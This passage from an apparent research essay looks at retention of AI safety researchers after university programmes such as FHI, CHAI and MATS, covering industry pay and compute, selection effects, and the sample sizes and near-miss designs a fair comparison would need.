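One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that the AI safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia because it thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. The study also found that charities and companies often have no formal ethics review, which makes research on human participants harder there and gives some researchers a reason to stay at universities.

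Palmer (2026), in *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, describes universities' fast-growing demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, at a time when other humanities scholars can hardly find jobs. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and some of its scholars would have been well placed for these posts if they had left in 2026 instead of 2021.

### Pay and computing

AI companies can pay far more than universities. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, 48% of the AI researchers in the study worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. By the end of that period, the top 1% earned at least $1.94 million a year in industry and about $392,000 in academia. Researchers who left academia permanently earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. According to the Chinese article, researchers under 40 were about six times as likely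 to leave as older ones, and about 70% of those who left were still at companies five years later.

These figures cover AI researchers in general. People who chose AI safety because they feared a catastrophe may care less about pay, and the top 1% of salaries are irrelevant to most former interns.

Computing power probably matters more to safety researchers than university affiliation. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that even the best universities cannot match their computing power. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who advised CHAI's students, joined Google DeepMind to get the data, computing power and budget she needed for research on the safety of the most advanced systems.

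Access to companies' computing power and models would have been a weaker reason to leave a university in 2018. The vase experiments needed little computing power, but someone studying whether a leading language model is deceiving its users needs access to the model, and preferably to details of how it was trained. Companies therefore attract researchers more strongly now than when the first interns and scholars chose their next jobs.

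But not everyone who leaves a university goes to a big AI company. A 2025 estimate, compiled largely from organisations' websites, lists about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety. About a fifth work in university groups, and about 15% work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Nearly all the rest work at charities, government institutes or smaller companies. The numbers are rough and probably too low for universities, because the list leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that. For CHAI, the list had 10 people, while a member of the centre put the number at about 18.

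### Is a move to a company a loss?

Under the definition used here, a researcher who joins a company's safety team has stayed in the field. They may also have more influence than before, since they can study a model before its release and argue for changes. Hiring by these teams sometimes brings new people into the field too. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprinted newspaper article from July 2026, reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had joined OpenAI's safety division while on leave from the University of Toronto.

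Frazier (2026) takes the opposite view in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, arguing that as professors and students leave for AI companies, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build, and the public may learn less from their research. In the study of 42,000 AI researchers, those who moved to industry permanently published 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* pointed out that much of the evidence about AI models comes from companies with a commercial reason to make them look robust.

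Some researchers have left company safety work because they were unhappy with it. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. These cases show that a company can be a bad place for a worried researcher to work, but not how often, because contented employees rarely make the news.

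Whether leaving a university is a loss depends largely on who leaves. Most interns were never going to become professors, so if one joins a good safety team, the field keeps a researcher and the university loses little. A professor who leaves stops training students, which at CHAI could eventually mean fewer mentors for interns.

Before ChatGPT, many companies let established academics they hired keep a part-time university post, but Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether such arrangements had become rarer. Other academics take leave and may come back. According to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there because returning to a university's limited equipment would be so hard.

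### Why simple comparisons mislead

Higher retention among participants in university programmes would not by itself show that universities are better at keeping people in the field. Suppose somebody traced every former participant and found that 75% of those from university programmes were still in the field, compared with 55% of those from independent workshops. That gap could appear even if neither kind of programme had any effect.

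Selection alone could give a university programme a higher retention rate than a workshop. Suppose that 80% of people who are already committed to AI safety stay in it whatever happens, and that 30% of undecided people do. A university programme that picks nine committed people for every undecided one will retain 75% of its participants, and a workshop that takes equal numbers of each will retain 55%.

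Programmes do select for commitment to the field. MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 cohort to rank various risks from AI, and scored how closely their answers matched its own ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth by this score but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Most of this difference arose because low scorers were less likely to get through the earlier stages of selection. Agreement with MATS about the risks is an imperfect measure of commitment, and the number of years an applicant had spent on AI safety was a weaker predictor. Still, people who share a programme's view of the risks are presumably more likely to keep working on them.

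Many participants also had similar plans already. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, when asked what they might have done without the programme, 24% of scholars chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% chose a job at a technology company unrelated to alignment. They could choose more than one answer, so some may have been considering both. Several of CHAI's interns and FHI's scholars were already committed in the same way.

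The comparison is even harder because people can attend several programmes. Someone whom CHAI rejected might have gone to AI Safety Camp and then to MATS. If an internship raises a person's chance of staying in the field by 15 percentage points, but half of the rejected applicants get an equal boost from another programme, the accepted group will be only 7.5 points ahead, which is half the internship's actual effect.

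Finally, the number of full-time workers in AI safety, including policy, grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to one set of estimates. Someone who finished at FHI in 2020 and could not find a suitable post may have come back when there were more jobs, and so may someone who had only attended a four-day workshop. A fair comparison should use people who applied in the same year and follow them for the same length of time. Otherwise it may mostly measure how easy it was to find work.

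### How many people a fair test would need

Even without selection effects, retention rates would be hard to compare between small groups, because the smaller the groups, the more their rates can differ by chance.

Researchers commonly design a study to have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of a given size. The second figure is the study's power. If the true retention rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

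*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 70% and 85%, the expression in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.1275 = 0.3375. Dividing this by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 15, and multiplying by 7.84 gives just under 118. A slightly more careful formula gives 121, so the study needs about 120 people in each group.

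| Retention rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | About 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | About 290 |
| 70% and 85% | About 120 |
| 70% and 90% | About 60 |
| 70% and 95% | About 35 |

FHI's two cohorts had 19 scholars in total. A comparison with 19 similar people would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 85% of people staying in the field. It could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 40% against 85%. If 16 of the 19 scholars (84%) had stayed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 60% to 97%.

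The 19 scholars are everyone who took part, not a sample, so we could learn from a full count exactly how many stayed in the field. We still could not tell from it whether the programme was the reason, because with 19 people, two or three chance events, such as an illness or an unexpected job offer, can change the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

A bigger comparison group would help only a little. Even if researchers knew that exactly 70% of similar people stayed in the field without the programme, they would need at least 45 scholars to detect a rise to 85%.

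The three university programmes together had almost enough people to detect a 15-point difference in retention. FHI's 19 scholars, CHAI's 30 named interns and SERI's roughly 70 participants in 2021 add up to about 119. But the programmes were very different, and nobody has published what most of these people did next. The real difference may also be smaller than 15 points. Hosting a programme at a university instead of a charity might change retention by five points, and detecting that would take more people than all three programmes had trained by 2021.

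### Better ways to find out

The most practical design compares applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. If a programme scores its applicants and takes the top 20, the people ranked 19th and 21st are probably about equally able and committed. Researchers would check how many in each group still worked in the field after, say, five years. They should decide in advance which jobs count, and whoever classifies the jobs should not know who got in. This is called a regression discontinuity design when it uses the scores of applicants on both sides of the cut-off to estimate how much outcomes jump there.

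FHI collected information on applicants it narrowly rejected but seems never to have published the results. CHAI has no single cut-off, because individual mentors choose the interns. But it could compare its interns with applicants who passed the programming test and impressed a mentor who had no room that year. Whether a mentor has room is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should be fairly similar.

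Researchers have used near misses to study early careers in other fields. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch grant programme for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, those who had just won a grant received more than twice as much research funding as those who had just missed one, partly because those who missed out applied for further grants less often. Near misses in AI safety might also give up after a rejection, and a difference in retention would then partly measure the harm of being turned down.

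Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied a Chilean programme for new companies and found signs that companies did better when they received training as well as money and office space. They found no evidence that money and office space helped without the training. Start-ups differ from researchers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a stipend and a desk would be enough to change somebody's career.

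Near-miss studies measure a programme's effect only on borderline applicants, who may benefit more or less than the strongest ones. They also can't separate the effect of the university from that of the rest of the programme. To do that, organisers would need to offer the same programme with and without a university host. They could ask applicants who were happy with either version to enter a lottery. Mentors might object, since many volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, but a lottery could still decide between applicants whom a mentor liked equally.

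No AI safety programme appears to have published a comparison of either kind. MATS, with about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers in summer 2026, would be large enough to try one. CHAI and SERI would probably have to combine several years of applicants, and would need to have kept records of the people they turned down.
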